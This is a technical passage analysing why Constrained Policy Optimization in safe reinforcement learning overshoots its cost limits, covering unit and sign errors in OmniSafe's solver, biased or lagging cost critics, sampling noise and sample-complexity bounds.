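For example, take $\delta = 0.01$ and $s = 0.02$. The predicted cost can change by at most $\sqrt{2 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.02} = 0.02$ per step, or 20 per episode. If the policy's episode cost is 20 and the limit is 25, then $c = -5$ and

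$$B = 0.02 - \frac{25}{0.02} \approx -1{,}250.$$

The code treats the whole trust region as under the limit and takes a step that optimizes reward alone, which could raise the episode cost to 40. With $c$ divided by 1,000, $B$ is about 0.019. The solver then treats the limit as cutting through the trust region and should hold the predicted cost at 25 or below.

The same mistake occurs when the cost is above the limit. At an episode cost of 30, $c = 5$ and $B$ is again about $-1{,}250$, so the code takes a pure recovery step and ignores reward. After rescaling, it would maximize reward among policies that bring the cost back to 25.

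The line search doesn't correct this. At $c = -5$ it allows the average predicted cost to rise by 5 per step, or 5,000 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so every policy passes. The cost test starts to work only after the policy exceeds the limit, when the allowance becomes zero, which is the same in any units.

With $s = 0.02$, the code reaches the constrained cases, 1 and 2, only when $c$ is within 0.02 of zero. OmniSafe averages 50 episode costs, each a whole number, so with a limit of 25 the average would have to be 24.98, 25.00 or 25.02. A larger $s$ would hardly change this. At $c = -5$, the code would use the constrained cases only if it predicted that one update could change the cost per step by 5, but a step costs at most 1. In effect, this version of CPO optimizes only reward when the average cost is below the limit and only cost when it is above.

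FSRL also leaves $c$ in cost per episode, and by default it divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, so the gradient no longer has cost units. A trust region of radius 0.01 can change the average of a standardized quantity by about $\sqrt{0.02} = 0.14$, apart from sampling noise. With FSRL's default limit of 10, the constrained cases can therefore apply only when the measured episode cost is between about 9.86 and 10.14.

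The README of CVPO, a different safe-learning method, explains this conversion from a limit per episode to a limit per step for the cost critic (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms). CVPO's developers keep every episode the same length because the estimate of the episode cost could otherwise become unstable. A corrected CPO would have the same problem on tasks where a robot can fall over and end an episode early, since the right divisor would change as the robot learned to stay upright.

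### A formula with the wrong sign

Dividing $c$ by 1,000 would bring the constrained cases into use, and would expose another problem. In cases 1 and 2, OmniSafe changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(H^{-1}g - \nu H^{-1}b\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the length of the step (it is not the $\lambda$ of advantage estimation) and $\nu$ is the penalty weight on cost. When the limit binds, the step has to land exactly on it, so $c + b^T\Delta\theta = 0$. With $r = g^T H^{-1} b$, solving for $\nu$ gives

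$$\nu = \frac{\lambda c + r}{s}.$$

OmniSafe instead computes $\max(0, \lambda c - r)/s$. The minus sign would be correct if $g$ were the gradient of a loss to minimize, but the code has already reversed that gradient to point toward higher reward. When actions that earn more reward also cost more, $r$ is positive, so $\lambda c - r$ is always negative while the policy is below the cost limit. This makes $\nu$ zero, and cost has no effect on the step even though the limit should matter in this situation.

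In an example with a two-parameter policy, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g = (1, 1)$, $b = (0.141, 0)$ and the rescaled gap is $c = -0.005$. The correct step raises the predicted episode cost by 5, to the limit. OmniSafe's formula gives $\nu = 0$, and the resulting step raises the predicted cost by 14. With rescaled units, the line search would cut this step to about a third of its length, which keeps the predicted cost under the limit but gives only about 38 percent of the available reward gain.

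With $c = 0.005$, the formula again gives $\nu = 0$, and the code proposes a step toward higher cost for a policy that already exceeds the limit. Every trial in the line search fails, so the policy does not change. FSRL reverses the sign of the cost gradient before solving the problem, which makes the same formula correct.

The two problems in OmniSafe hide each other. As long as $c$ is in the wrong units, the code almost never reaches the formula.

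### Checking the reading against real runs

Source code shows which formula a program evaluates, but not the values of $s$ and $c$ in a training run. OmniSafe's logs can supply them. The library records the case number and $s$ at every update, so anyone with old CPO logs can count the cases. If the units have the effect described here, cases 1 and 2 should be almost absent on tasks with 1,000-step episodes, and the log should alternate between reward steps and recovery steps. If cases 1 and 2 are common, something else in the library must convert the units.

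*OmniSafe* (2023) reports that the library's developers tested its algorithms on Safety Gym and a set of simulated running tasks to confirm that the results matched the original papers. This comparison can catch an algorithm that fails outright, but it could easily miss a faulty solver that reaches similar scores by switching back and forth across the cost limit. The documentation for the stable release, *Second Order Algorithms*, lists the same line-search function with the same default settings, so the acceptance tests are not limited to a development version.

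### Discounted advantages and an undiscounted limit

Even a correct conversion would be approximate, because the cost advantages discount future costs and the episode cost does not. Suppose an action leads the robot into a cluttered area and adds 0.01 to the expected cost of each of the next 500 steps. The expected episode cost rises by 5, but at $\gamma = 0.99$, FSRL's default, the discounted cost rises by only about 1. Multiplying the average advantage by 1,000 therefore gives a roughly correct estimate for costs that follow an action quickly, but a far too low one for costs that build up slowly.

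There is a smaller error in the opposite direction. When an episode reaches its time limit, OmniSafe adds the cost critic's prediction for the steps that would have followed. These predicted costs affect the advantages near the end of the episode, but the measured episode cost only includes costs up to step 1,000.

### An average that includes earlier policies

The constraint gap $c$ is also partly out of date, because OmniSafe's CPO computes it from the average cost of the last 50 episodes, which the logger keeps across updates. According to OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the default batch is 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. The average therefore contains 20 episodes from the current policy, 20 from the one before it and 10 from the one before that. If the cost jumps by 10 and stays there, $c$ is 4 higher than before the jump at the first update, 8 higher at the second and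 10 higher at the third.

Parallel training makes the delay longer because each process keeps its own window of 50 episodes. If four processes each collect 5 episodes per update, the average covers the last ten updates.

A longer window makes the estimate less noisy, and a solver that responded in proportion to the gap could tolerate some delay. The delay is worse when combined with the switch between reward and recovery steps. Suppose the limit is 25, every reward step raises the true episode cost by 10, and every recovery step lowers it by 10. Starting from a policy whose cost has stayed at 20, the code behaves as follows.

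| Update | True episode cost | 50-episode average | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Reward |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | Reward |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | Recovery |
| 4 | 30 | 34 | Recovery |
| 5 | 20 | 28 | Recovery |
| 6 | 10 | 18 | Reward |
| 7 | 20 | 16 | Reward |
| 8 | 30 | 22 | Reward |
| 9 | 40 | 32 | Recovery |

At update 2 the policy is already over the limit, but the average is still 24, so the code takes another reward step. At update 5 the policy is back under the limit, but the code keeps cutting cost. The cost cycles between 10 and 40 every six updates. If $c$ came from the current batch alone, the cost would alternate between 20 and 30. If the code kept the 50-episode average but the solver changed the predicted cost by exactly the measured gap, the cost would rise to 28 and then settle at 25.

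Milosevic and colleagues observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the constraint in practice. The switch could explain this, but noisy cost estimates could also cause the oscillation in a correct implementation.

In the table, the average cost over a full cycle is exactly 25, so switching and delay alone do not explain a cost that stays too high. A recovery step takes the largest predicted fall in cost that the trust region allows, so its predicted decrease should be at least as large as the predicted increase from a reward step. The average is above the limit only if reward steps actually raise the cost by more than recovery steps lower it. If they add 10 and remove 4, for instance, the average settles at 28 even when $c$ comes from the current batch. Linearization contributes to this imbalance when unsafe actions are rare, and so would a cost critic that underestimates the cost of new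 behavior.

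## Cost critics that are biased or out of date

A cost critic that underestimates the cost of new behavior could keep CPO above its limit, but many critic errors would not. CPO measures the current cost from finished episodes and uses the critic only to predict how an update will change it. A critic error therefore affects the constraint only if it alters the predicted change.

### From the critic to the step

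CPO's constraint gap $c$ can be noisy, but it doesn't depend on the cost critic. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) defines two estimates of the cost level, one from sampled costs and one from the cost critic's values. With the second estimate, a critic that is 5 too low makes the estimated level 5 too low as well, an error CPO avoids.

The critic's predictions feed the cost advantages, these give the cost gradient $b$, and $b$ shapes the proposed step. Let $e(s)$ be the critic's prediction for a state minus the true value. The resulting error in the cost advantage is

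$$-e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+1+l}).$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same for every action in state $s_t$, so it adds noise to $b$ but no bias. The sum depends on which states the action leads to. Its weights add up to 0.99 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, and to zero at $\lambda = 1$.

If the critic's estimates are 3 too low in every state, the error is the same for all actions and $b$ is still right on average. If they are 3 too low only near hazards, the critic underestimates the cost of actions that lead there. The solver then shifts the policy toward those actions if they earn more reward, and the line search cannot detect the error.

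CPO needs a cost critic that gets the differences between states right. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, argues that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks actions correctly, but that a cost critic that underestimates may lead to unsafe policies. CPO can tolerate a cost critic whose estimates are all off by the same amount, but a correct ranking is not enough, because the solver compares the size of the predicted cost change with the gap between the current cost and the limit.

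A critic that misjudges only the size of cost changes does not keep the cost above the limit, at least when the code handles units correctly. Suppose the critic halves every difference between states, the limit is 25 and the current cost is 20. The solver allows a predicted rise of 5, but the cost actually rises by 10, to 30. The next update removes a predicted 5 and an actual 10, returning the cost to 20. The cost keeps oscillating between 20 and 30, so its average is 25, the limit. If the critic predicts more than half of each real change, the cost converges to 25. Recovery steps do not depend on the length of $b$, which cancels out of their formula.

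A violation lasts only if the critic's error is one-sided, as when the critic predicts the cost of familiar behavior but not the cost of new behavior that earns more reward.

### What λ trades off

A higher $\lambda$ makes CPO rely less on the critic but adds noise. The table shows the size of both effects for a policy with about 9,000 parameters, the same size as the 2017 humanoid's, and a batch of 50,000 steps.

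| Cost $\lambda$ | Share of a missed cost, 10 steps ahead, that the advantage includes | Noise in one cost advantage (standard deviation) | Largest predicted fall in discounted cost | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.18 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.92 | 43% | 0.39 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.48 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.56 | 19.2 | 0.8 |

The second column assumes that the critic predicts no cost from a hazard until the robot enters it, so the advantage includes only a share $\lambda^{10}$ of the cost. The other columns assume a perfect critic and a robot that is unsafe on a random 2.5 percent of its steps. Noise in the advantages adds random error to $b$ for every policy parameter. If the steps are independent, this raises $s = b^T H^{-1} b$ by about $\sigma^2 n/N$, where $\sigma$ is the noise, $n$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of steps. The last two columns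 use a true $s$ of 0.02, with $b$ measured per step, and a trust-region radius of 0.01.

At $\lambda = 1$, the noise makes CPO predict that one step could lower the discounted cost by 19, when the real fall would be less than 1. The humanoid's limit in 2017 was 10, so even at twice the limit CPO would expect to get back under it in one step and would not take a recovery step. These figures are rough because successive steps of a robot are correlated, which increases the noise, while CPO's approximate solution for $H^{-1}b$ suppresses some of it.

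This matches the overestimated cost gradients that Achiam and colleagues found at $\lambda = 1$ on the quadruped and the humanoid. The choice of $\lambda$ made no difference for the point robot, whose episodes lasted 15 to 65 steps, compared with 500 to 1,000 for the other two. Shorter episodes have fewer later costs to add noise.

Their appendix gives no violation figures for each value of $\lambda$ they tried, and the search over $\lambda$ provides little evidence about critic bias. If the critic had missed many distant costs, $\lambda = 0.92$ should have worked better than $0.5$, but it worked slightly worse.

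A better critic also reduces the noise at high $\lambda$, because the advantage subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed costs. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) tested this on three simulated running and hopping robots. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 cut PPO's reward by more than 40 percent on two of them, while a simple policy-gradient method that trained its critic for 100 steps per update lost only about a tenth on each.

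### Why rare costs are hard to learn

A critic learns by reducing its average squared error, and rare costs contribute little to that average. Suppose 2.5 percent of states lie close to a hazard and have a true future cost of 8, while the rest have a future cost of 5. If the critic learns from observed discounted costs with the noise in the last row of the table, a perfect critic has an average squared error of 2.44. A critic that predicts the overall average everywhere has an error of 2.66, only 9 percent higher. Yet CPO needs the difference between 5 and 8 to steer away from hazards.

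Costs of 0 or 1 make this worse, because a near miss and a wide detour both get a cost of 0. The critic can learn that a near miss is dangerous only from other episodes in which the robot passed through similar states and entered the hazard. Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state, partly to smooth out these sparse costs.

The targets can also carry old errors forward. Ilyas and colleagues describe the usual target as the previous critic's prediction plus the estimated advantage. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a newly discovered hazard hardly changes the target for a state ten steps earlier, so that state's predicted cost takes several updates to reflect the hazard. A critic can therefore fit its targets closely and still be wrong. In their 2018 experiments, reward critics had low error on their own targets, even on new data, but were off by about 50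 percent when compared with the robots' actual returns.

Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a near-exact value function to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. Replacing the trained critic with this function made the gradient estimates much less noisy, especially at the small batch sizes that were standard then.

### Critics that lag behind the policy

CPO's critics learned from earlier policies, so they are out of date whenever behavior changes quickly. Suppose the true future cost near a hazard rises by 1 at every update because the robot is learning to run faster, and each refit removes half of the critic's error. The estimate that CPO uses then settles at 2 below the true value. Even a perfect refit would leave it 1 too low, since the policy changes again before CPO uses the new critic. Away from hazards, higher speed may add no cost, so this lag distorts the estimated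 cost differences between states and therefore $b$.

A critic that lags behind the policy underestimates costs while they rise and overestimates them while they fall. Lag alone would therefore lead a robot to exceed its cost limit when it learns something new, and then to be too cautious.

Wang and colleagues found that the true value often changes much faster than the critic's predictions. By default, the four libraries they list train the critic for 5 to 80 steps per update. In their experiments with the simple policy-gradient method, the gap between predicted and actual reward shrank as they added critic steps and eventually fluctuated around zero. Performance leveled off at about 50 steps.

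A small trust region may not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues show that in tasks where small disturbances grow quickly, the value can change in proportion to a fractional power of the policy's step size. If that power is 0.5, a step 100 times smaller may reduce the change only tenfold. Their analysis and experiments concern reward, but the argument about step size applies equally to cost.

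*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) separates the critic's tracking lag from approximation error, which remains when the network cannot represent the true value function. Extra training steps can reduce the lag but not the approximation error.

### Direct measurements of the cost critic

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias of the cost critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method whose penalty weight also responds to the current excess over the cost limit and to how fast the cost is rising. They compared each critic's predictions for various states with true values, which they obtained by averaging discounted costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. In several environments, both critics consistently underestimated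 cost during training. Lag is unlikely to fully explain this, because a critic that lags behind the policy should overestimate cost whenever the cost falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost. If two actions both have a true cost of 5 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the lower estimate averages 4.5, so the algorithm underestimates the cost. This explanation fits methods that learn the cost of each action and choose the minimum. It fits CPO less well, because CPO's critic predicts the cost of a state under the current policy and learns from what that policy did. The measurements are good evidence of the bias, but its cause is still uncertain.

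It is also unclear how much of the bias affects the constraint. Gao and colleagues plotted the prediction minus the true value, and any part of that error that is the same in all states cancels out of $b$. A more relevant test would check how well the critic compares actions. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) runs such a test on a PPO reward critic in a trading game with a known solution. At states not used in training, it checks whether the critic ranks two actions, one 10 units above the policy's choice and one 10 units below, in the same order as complete simulated returns. The paper concludes that inaccurate ranking is a plausible reason for PPO's weak results in one version of the game. The same test on CPO's cost critic would measure the errors that can affect $b$.

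### Methods that rely more on the critic

Much of the work on underestimated costs concerns off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies, and offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Both depend more heavily on their critics than CPO does. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the standard off-policy Lagrangian method, in which the critic's cost estimates determine both the policy update and the penalty weight. If those estimates are uniformly too low, the weight can fall while the real cost is above the limit, whereas in CPO the same error would cancel.

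Their remedy is to subtract the difference between the critic's average estimate and the mean cost of recent episodes. They call this a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different stretches of time. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) also use an off-policy method, but they run fresh episodes at intervals and update the penalty weight from the measured costs. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CVPO; Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) imposes the limit itself on a learned cost estimate.

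Other methods deliberately overestimate cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses their worst-case estimate, and *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions. A uniform increase would not help CPO, but an increase limited to unfamiliar states could counteract the one-sided error that produces lasting violations.

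### Tests of a better critic

The closest test in CPO also comes from Gao and colleagues. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. An adjustable weight increases this extra cost when the critic's estimate is too low and reduces it when the estimate is too high. MICE's estimates were much closer to the true values than the baselines' estimates. With six random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25, the CPO version of MICE kept to the limit better than plain CPO, at similar reward.

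However, the extra cost also enters the constraint. Gao and colleagues derive a bound for MICE that is lower than CPO's by the expected extra cost, so the method would reduce violations even if the critic were no more accurate. The weight on the extra cost shrinks over training, so this safety margin should apply mainly to the early updates.

They also replaced the extra cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so adding more cost does not by itself explain the benefit. But a constant does not distinguish hazardous states from safe ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether MICE works because its critic is accurate or because it adds a margin in the right places.

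Another variant used the higher of two cost critics' estimates, with no extra cost. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and MICE kept to the cost limit better. Gao and colleagues tested this variant only with PID Lagrangian, on two navigation tasks.

No one appears to have published an experiment that replaces only CPO's cost critic with an accurate one and measures the change in violations. A researcher could do this with the method of Ilyas and colleagues by fitting a cost critic at each update to millions of extra steps from the current policy. The researcher would use this critic only to compute the cost advantages and would keep CPO's usual batch, constraint gap and trust region. If the violations persisted, the critic could not be their main cause.

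## How noisy the measured cost is

Even with a perfect cost critic, CPO would still have to estimate the constraint gap $c$ and the cost gradient $b$ from one batch of episodes. Errors in $c$ scatter the cost around the limit and largely cancel over many updates, but errors in $b$ can keep the cost above the limit because the solver favors steps whose cost is underestimated from the batch. CPO's theorem doesn't account for either kind of error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* extends the bound to a limit on the probability of high-cost episodes, but it also leaves out errors from estimating costs and advantages on sampled episodes.

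### The standard error of the constraint gap

If a batch contains $M$ episodes with costs $C_1, \dots, C_M$, the estimated gap and its standard error are

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i - d, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the episode cost under the current policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exact expected cost would take infinitely many episodes, so every algorithm has to work with an estimate.

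Suppose $\sigma$ is 30 and the batch has 30 episodes, so the standard error is 5.5. If the cost limit is 25 and a policy's true expected cost is 30, its measured cost falls below the limit about 18 percent of the time. With 20 episodes, the standard error is 6.7 and this happens about 23 percent of the time. When it does, the solver treats the unsafe policy as safe and optimizes for reward, and the line search lets the predicted cost rise.

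These percentages assume that the batch average follows a normal distribution, but a lopsided cost distribution can give the same result. If 90 percent of episodes cost 20 and the rest cost 120, the mean and standard deviation are both 30. The average cost measured over 30 episodes then falls below 25 whenever the batch contains at most one expensive episode, which again happens 18 percent of the time.

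The value $\sigma = 30$ is an assumption. If each of 1,000 steps were unsafe independently with a probability of 2.5 percent, $\sigma$ would be only 5. But a robot that enters a hazard usually stays there for a while. If its visits last 18 steps on average and vary randomly in length, $\sigma$ is about 30 for a policy with an expected cost of 25. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) ran one trained policy per task for 40 episodes, and the navigation episodes with the highest costs accumulated them over much of the run, which is consistent with clustered costs.

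In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the final policies on a navigation task with a cost limit of 100 typically had a mean cost 5 standard deviations below the limit, so $\sigma$ was at most about 20. Those policies had learned to avoid high-cost episodes, however, and the cost can vary more for a policy that only has to meet a limit on its average cost. With $\sigma = 20$ and 30 episodes, the standard error would be 3.7, and a policy with a true cost of 30 would seem to meet a limit of 25 about 9 percent of the time.

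The noise is largest relative to the gap near the cost limit, where CPO is supposed to operate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* divides the variance of the estimate by the square of the true gap, which for a limit on the mean cost gives $\sigma^2/(M c^2)$. In the first example this ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the gap. The ratio grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit.

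Using more episodes per batch reduces the noise, but slowly. Cutting the standard error from 5.5 to 1 takes 900 episodes, or 900,000 steps. Ray and colleagues trained their two simpler robots for 10 million steps, which is enough for 333 updates with batches of 30 episodes but only 11 with batches of 900.

### Episodes per update in the published experiments

The number of episodes follows from the published batch sizes and episode lengths. The last column assumes that $\sigma$ is 1.2 times the limit, as in the example where $\sigma$ is 30 and the limit is 25.

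| Experiment | Steps per update | Steps per episode | Episodes per update | Standard error, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather (2017) | 50,000 | 15 | 3,300 | – |
| Point-Circle (2017) | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 4% |
| Ant-Circle (2017) | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 8% |
| Ant-Gather (2017) | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | – |
| Humanoid-Circle (2017) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 17% |
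| Safety Gym, four-legged robot (2019) | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 15% |
| Safety Gym, two simpler robots (2019) | 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 22% |
| OmniSafe default, one batch | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 27% |

The Gather tasks need a separate calculation because their costs are rare. In Point-Gather, each bomb the robot collects costs 1, and the limit is 0.1 per episode. At the limit, at most one episode in ten has any cost, and $\sigma$ is about 0.32, or three times the limit. The standard error is about 5 percent of the limit with the 3,300 episodes, and would be 58 percent with 30.

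Achiam and colleagues report that CPO followed the limit almost exactly in Point-Circle and Point-Gather, the two tasks with the most episodes per update. Less noise in the measured cost could explain this, but those tasks were also easier in other ways. The point robot has 9 state variables and 2 actions, while the humanoid has 102 and 10, and the point robot's short episodes leave little time for a change in behavior to alter which states it visits.

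Other comparisons fit the noise explanation less well. The humanoid's cost settled near its limit with only 50 episodes per update. In Safety Gym, CPO did worse on the four-legged robot than on the two simpler ones, even with twice as many episodes per update. The four-legged robot also has to learn to walk, so the comparison does not rule out noise as a cause, but the number of episodes alone cannot explain the pattern.

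### Noise in the gap mostly averages out

Suppose a correct solver changes the true cost by exactly the measured gap between the cost and its limit. After each update, the true cost equals the limit minus the error in the last measurement. With a limit of 25 and a standard error of 5.5, the policy exceeds the limit half the time, by an average of 4.4 when it does, but its long-run average cost is still 25.

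Some metrics can count this scatter as a violation. Ray and colleagues set negative excess to zero when they compute normalized violation, so a policy whose cost scatters around the limit in this way would have an average excess of about 2.2 unsafe steps per episode, far less than they found for CPO.

The cost would vary more with code that switches between pure reward steps and recovery steps, because such code takes a full step in the wrong direction when $c$ has the wrong sign. OmniSafe averages the cost over 50 episodes, which makes a wrong sign less likely but delays the response to changes in cost.

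### Why noise in the gradient does not average out

An optimizer that compares many updates using noisy cost estimates tends to choose one whose cost is underestimated. Suppose ten possible updates all have a true cost of 27, the limit is 25, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. Each update has a 25 percent chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the ten does. An optimizer that searches for an update that appears to meet the limit will therefore usually find one, even though all ten exceed it.

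CPO is open to this selection effect because the 2017 algorithm uses the same batch of episodes to estimate $g$, $b$, $H$ and $c$ and to enforce the sampled constraints in its line search. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) describes the same problem in a setting with finitely many states. If an algorithm chooses its policy by enforcing an estimated cost constraint, the policy becomes correlated with the errors in the estimate.

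We can calculate the size of the effect in CPO for a simplified case. Rescale the parameters so that $H$ is the identity matrix, and suppose the policy is at its cost limit. The solver takes the reward gradient, removes the part that points along the estimated cost gradient, and extends the rest to the edge of the trust region. If the estimated cost gradient is partly random, the solver removes only some of the true cost direction. When more reward also means more cost, the part of the true cost direction left in the step raises the cost.

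Let $\kappa$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true cost gradient, and $\rho$ the cosine between the estimated reward gradient and the true cost gradient. If the noise in the two estimated gradients is unrelated, an update with a predicted cost change of zero actually raises the cost per step by

$$\sqrt{2\delta s}\;\frac{\rho\,(1-\kappa^2)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2\kappa^2}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_A^2\, n/(sN)}},$$

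where $s = b^T H^{-1} b$ for the true gradient, $\sigma_A$ is the noise in one cost advantage, $n$ is the number of policy parameters and $N$ is the number of steps in the batch. The rise is zero when the estimate is exact ($\kappa = 1$) and positive whenever $\rho$ is positive and $\kappa$ is below 1.

The ratio $n/N$ was about 0.18 for the 2017 humanoid and at least 2 for the two simpler Safety Gym robots. The Safety Gym policies had two hidden layers of 256 units, so the connections between those layers alone account for about 66,000 parameters. The table uses $s = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma_A = 0.18$, which is the noise at $\lambda = 0.5$ in the earlier critic example.

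| Policy parameters | Steps per batch | Cosine $\kappa$ | Actual rise in episode cost when the predicted change is zero | Where the cost settles, for a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 50,000 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 66,000 | 60,000 | 0.60 | 6.7 | 41 |
| 66,000 | 30,000 | 0.47 | 8.0 | 53 |

The cost settles where the correction for the measured gap balances the unintended rise. Noise also weakens that correction, because part of the step goes in a random direction. The cost can therefore stay well above the limit even when the critic is perfect, the code handles units correctly and every estimate is unbiased. A Lagrangian weight would eventually correct for this, as it would for any persistent prediction error.

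The values of $\rho$ and $s$ are assumptions, so these numbers illustrate how the effect scales and are not estimates for a real robot. As in the critic example, correlated steps would add noise.

The approximate solution for $H^{-1}b$, by contrast, suppresses some of the noise. The conjugate gradient method stops after a limited number of iterations, and implementations usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, called damping. Both tend to keep the step out of directions in which the batch provides little information about the policy's behavior. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, which have 2 actions, the $H$ estimated from 30,000 states has rank at most about 60,000. This is less than the number of parameters, so $H$ has no inverse without damping.

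The approximation also adds its own error, because CPO then solves a slightly different problem. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this error but also the Taylor approximations, so its results cannot be used to measure how much the conjugate gradient error matters.

### Measured gradients and batch sizes

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) models the accuracy of an estimated policy gradient with a similar formula. The expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients rises toward a ceiling as the batch grows, and a noise scale determines how large the batch must be to get close to that ceiling. According to the paper, this cosine does not rank estimators by how much they improve the policy if the algorithm rescales the gradient, as CPO does with $H^{-1}$. The calculation above partly avoids this problem because it measures angles after the rescaling.

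Experiments on reward give conflicting evidence about how much gradient noise matters. Ilyas and colleagues compared gradients from batches of various sizes with a reference gradient from about a million samples, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* cites their work as evidence that inaccurate gradient estimates cause training to fail. But *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) points out that agents trained with the usual batch sizes solve their tasks, so the estimates are good enough to learn from. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, the better-performing configurations had less accurate gradients.

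These counterexamples are weak evidence about cost limits, because meeting a limit also depends on the size of the predicted change. A cosine of 0.47 may be enough to improve reward steadily, but in the table it leaves the cost at about twice its limit.

The most direct test would be to run the same CPO code with several batch sizes and compare the violations. If the selection effect is responsible, the excess should shrink as $n/N$ falls, whether the researcher collects more steps or uses a smaller network. With noise in $c$ alone, the scatter should shrink but the average should hardly change.

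*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) varies the batch size as part of a new algorithm, ESPO, which collects more data when the reward and cost gradients conflict and less when they agree. The paper reports that ESPO needs far fewer samples while staying safe and earning more reward. This suggests that extra data is most useful when the gradients conflict, which is also when the formula above gives a larger error. However, ESPO also changes the update rule, optimizing only cost after a violation, only reward when there is none, and both when the violation is mild, so the result does not show how CPO's violations depend on batch size.

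### How many samples exact satisfaction needs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases its reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the limit permits. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

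$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which a policy can stay under the limit. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

The strict goal takes more samples because the algorithm has to aim below the limit. Aiming below it by some margin can reduce the reward by up to that margin divided by $(1-\gamma)\zeta$. To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm must keep the margin at or below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ and estimate the cost at least that precisely. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed estimation error.

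The episode limit of 25 is about 5 in discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.995$. If the safest policy has zero cost, $\zeta = 5$ and strict satisfaction takes about 1,600 times as many samples as relaxed satisfaction. If the safest policy has a discounted cost of 4, the factor is 40,000.

The 2022 result assumes a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action, which a robot learning by trial and error does not have. Liu, Li and Yang removed this assumption. For episodes of $H$ steps ($H$ is not a matrix here), their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the relaxed case and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in the strict case. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the strict case again needs about 1,600 times as many episodes if a policy with no cost exists.

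Two other papers extend the strict result, also by tightening the limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several limits at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers long-run averages, and its bound also grows with $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

All these results assume a finite number of states and actions, so they give no usable number for a robot with continuous sensor readings. They also describe purpose-built algorithms, not CPO. They explain why satisfying a cost limit exactly takes many samples, but not why a violation would be large, because when small violations are allowed (relaxed feasibility), a constrained problem takes about as many samples as an unconstrained one.

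## Safety Gym: the benchmark that reversed the first result

CPO stayed close to its cost limits in the original 2017 experiments, but not in the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark. The prediction errors described so far could have caused the 2019 result, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the benchmark cannot show which error was responsible.

### Circle and Gather, 2017

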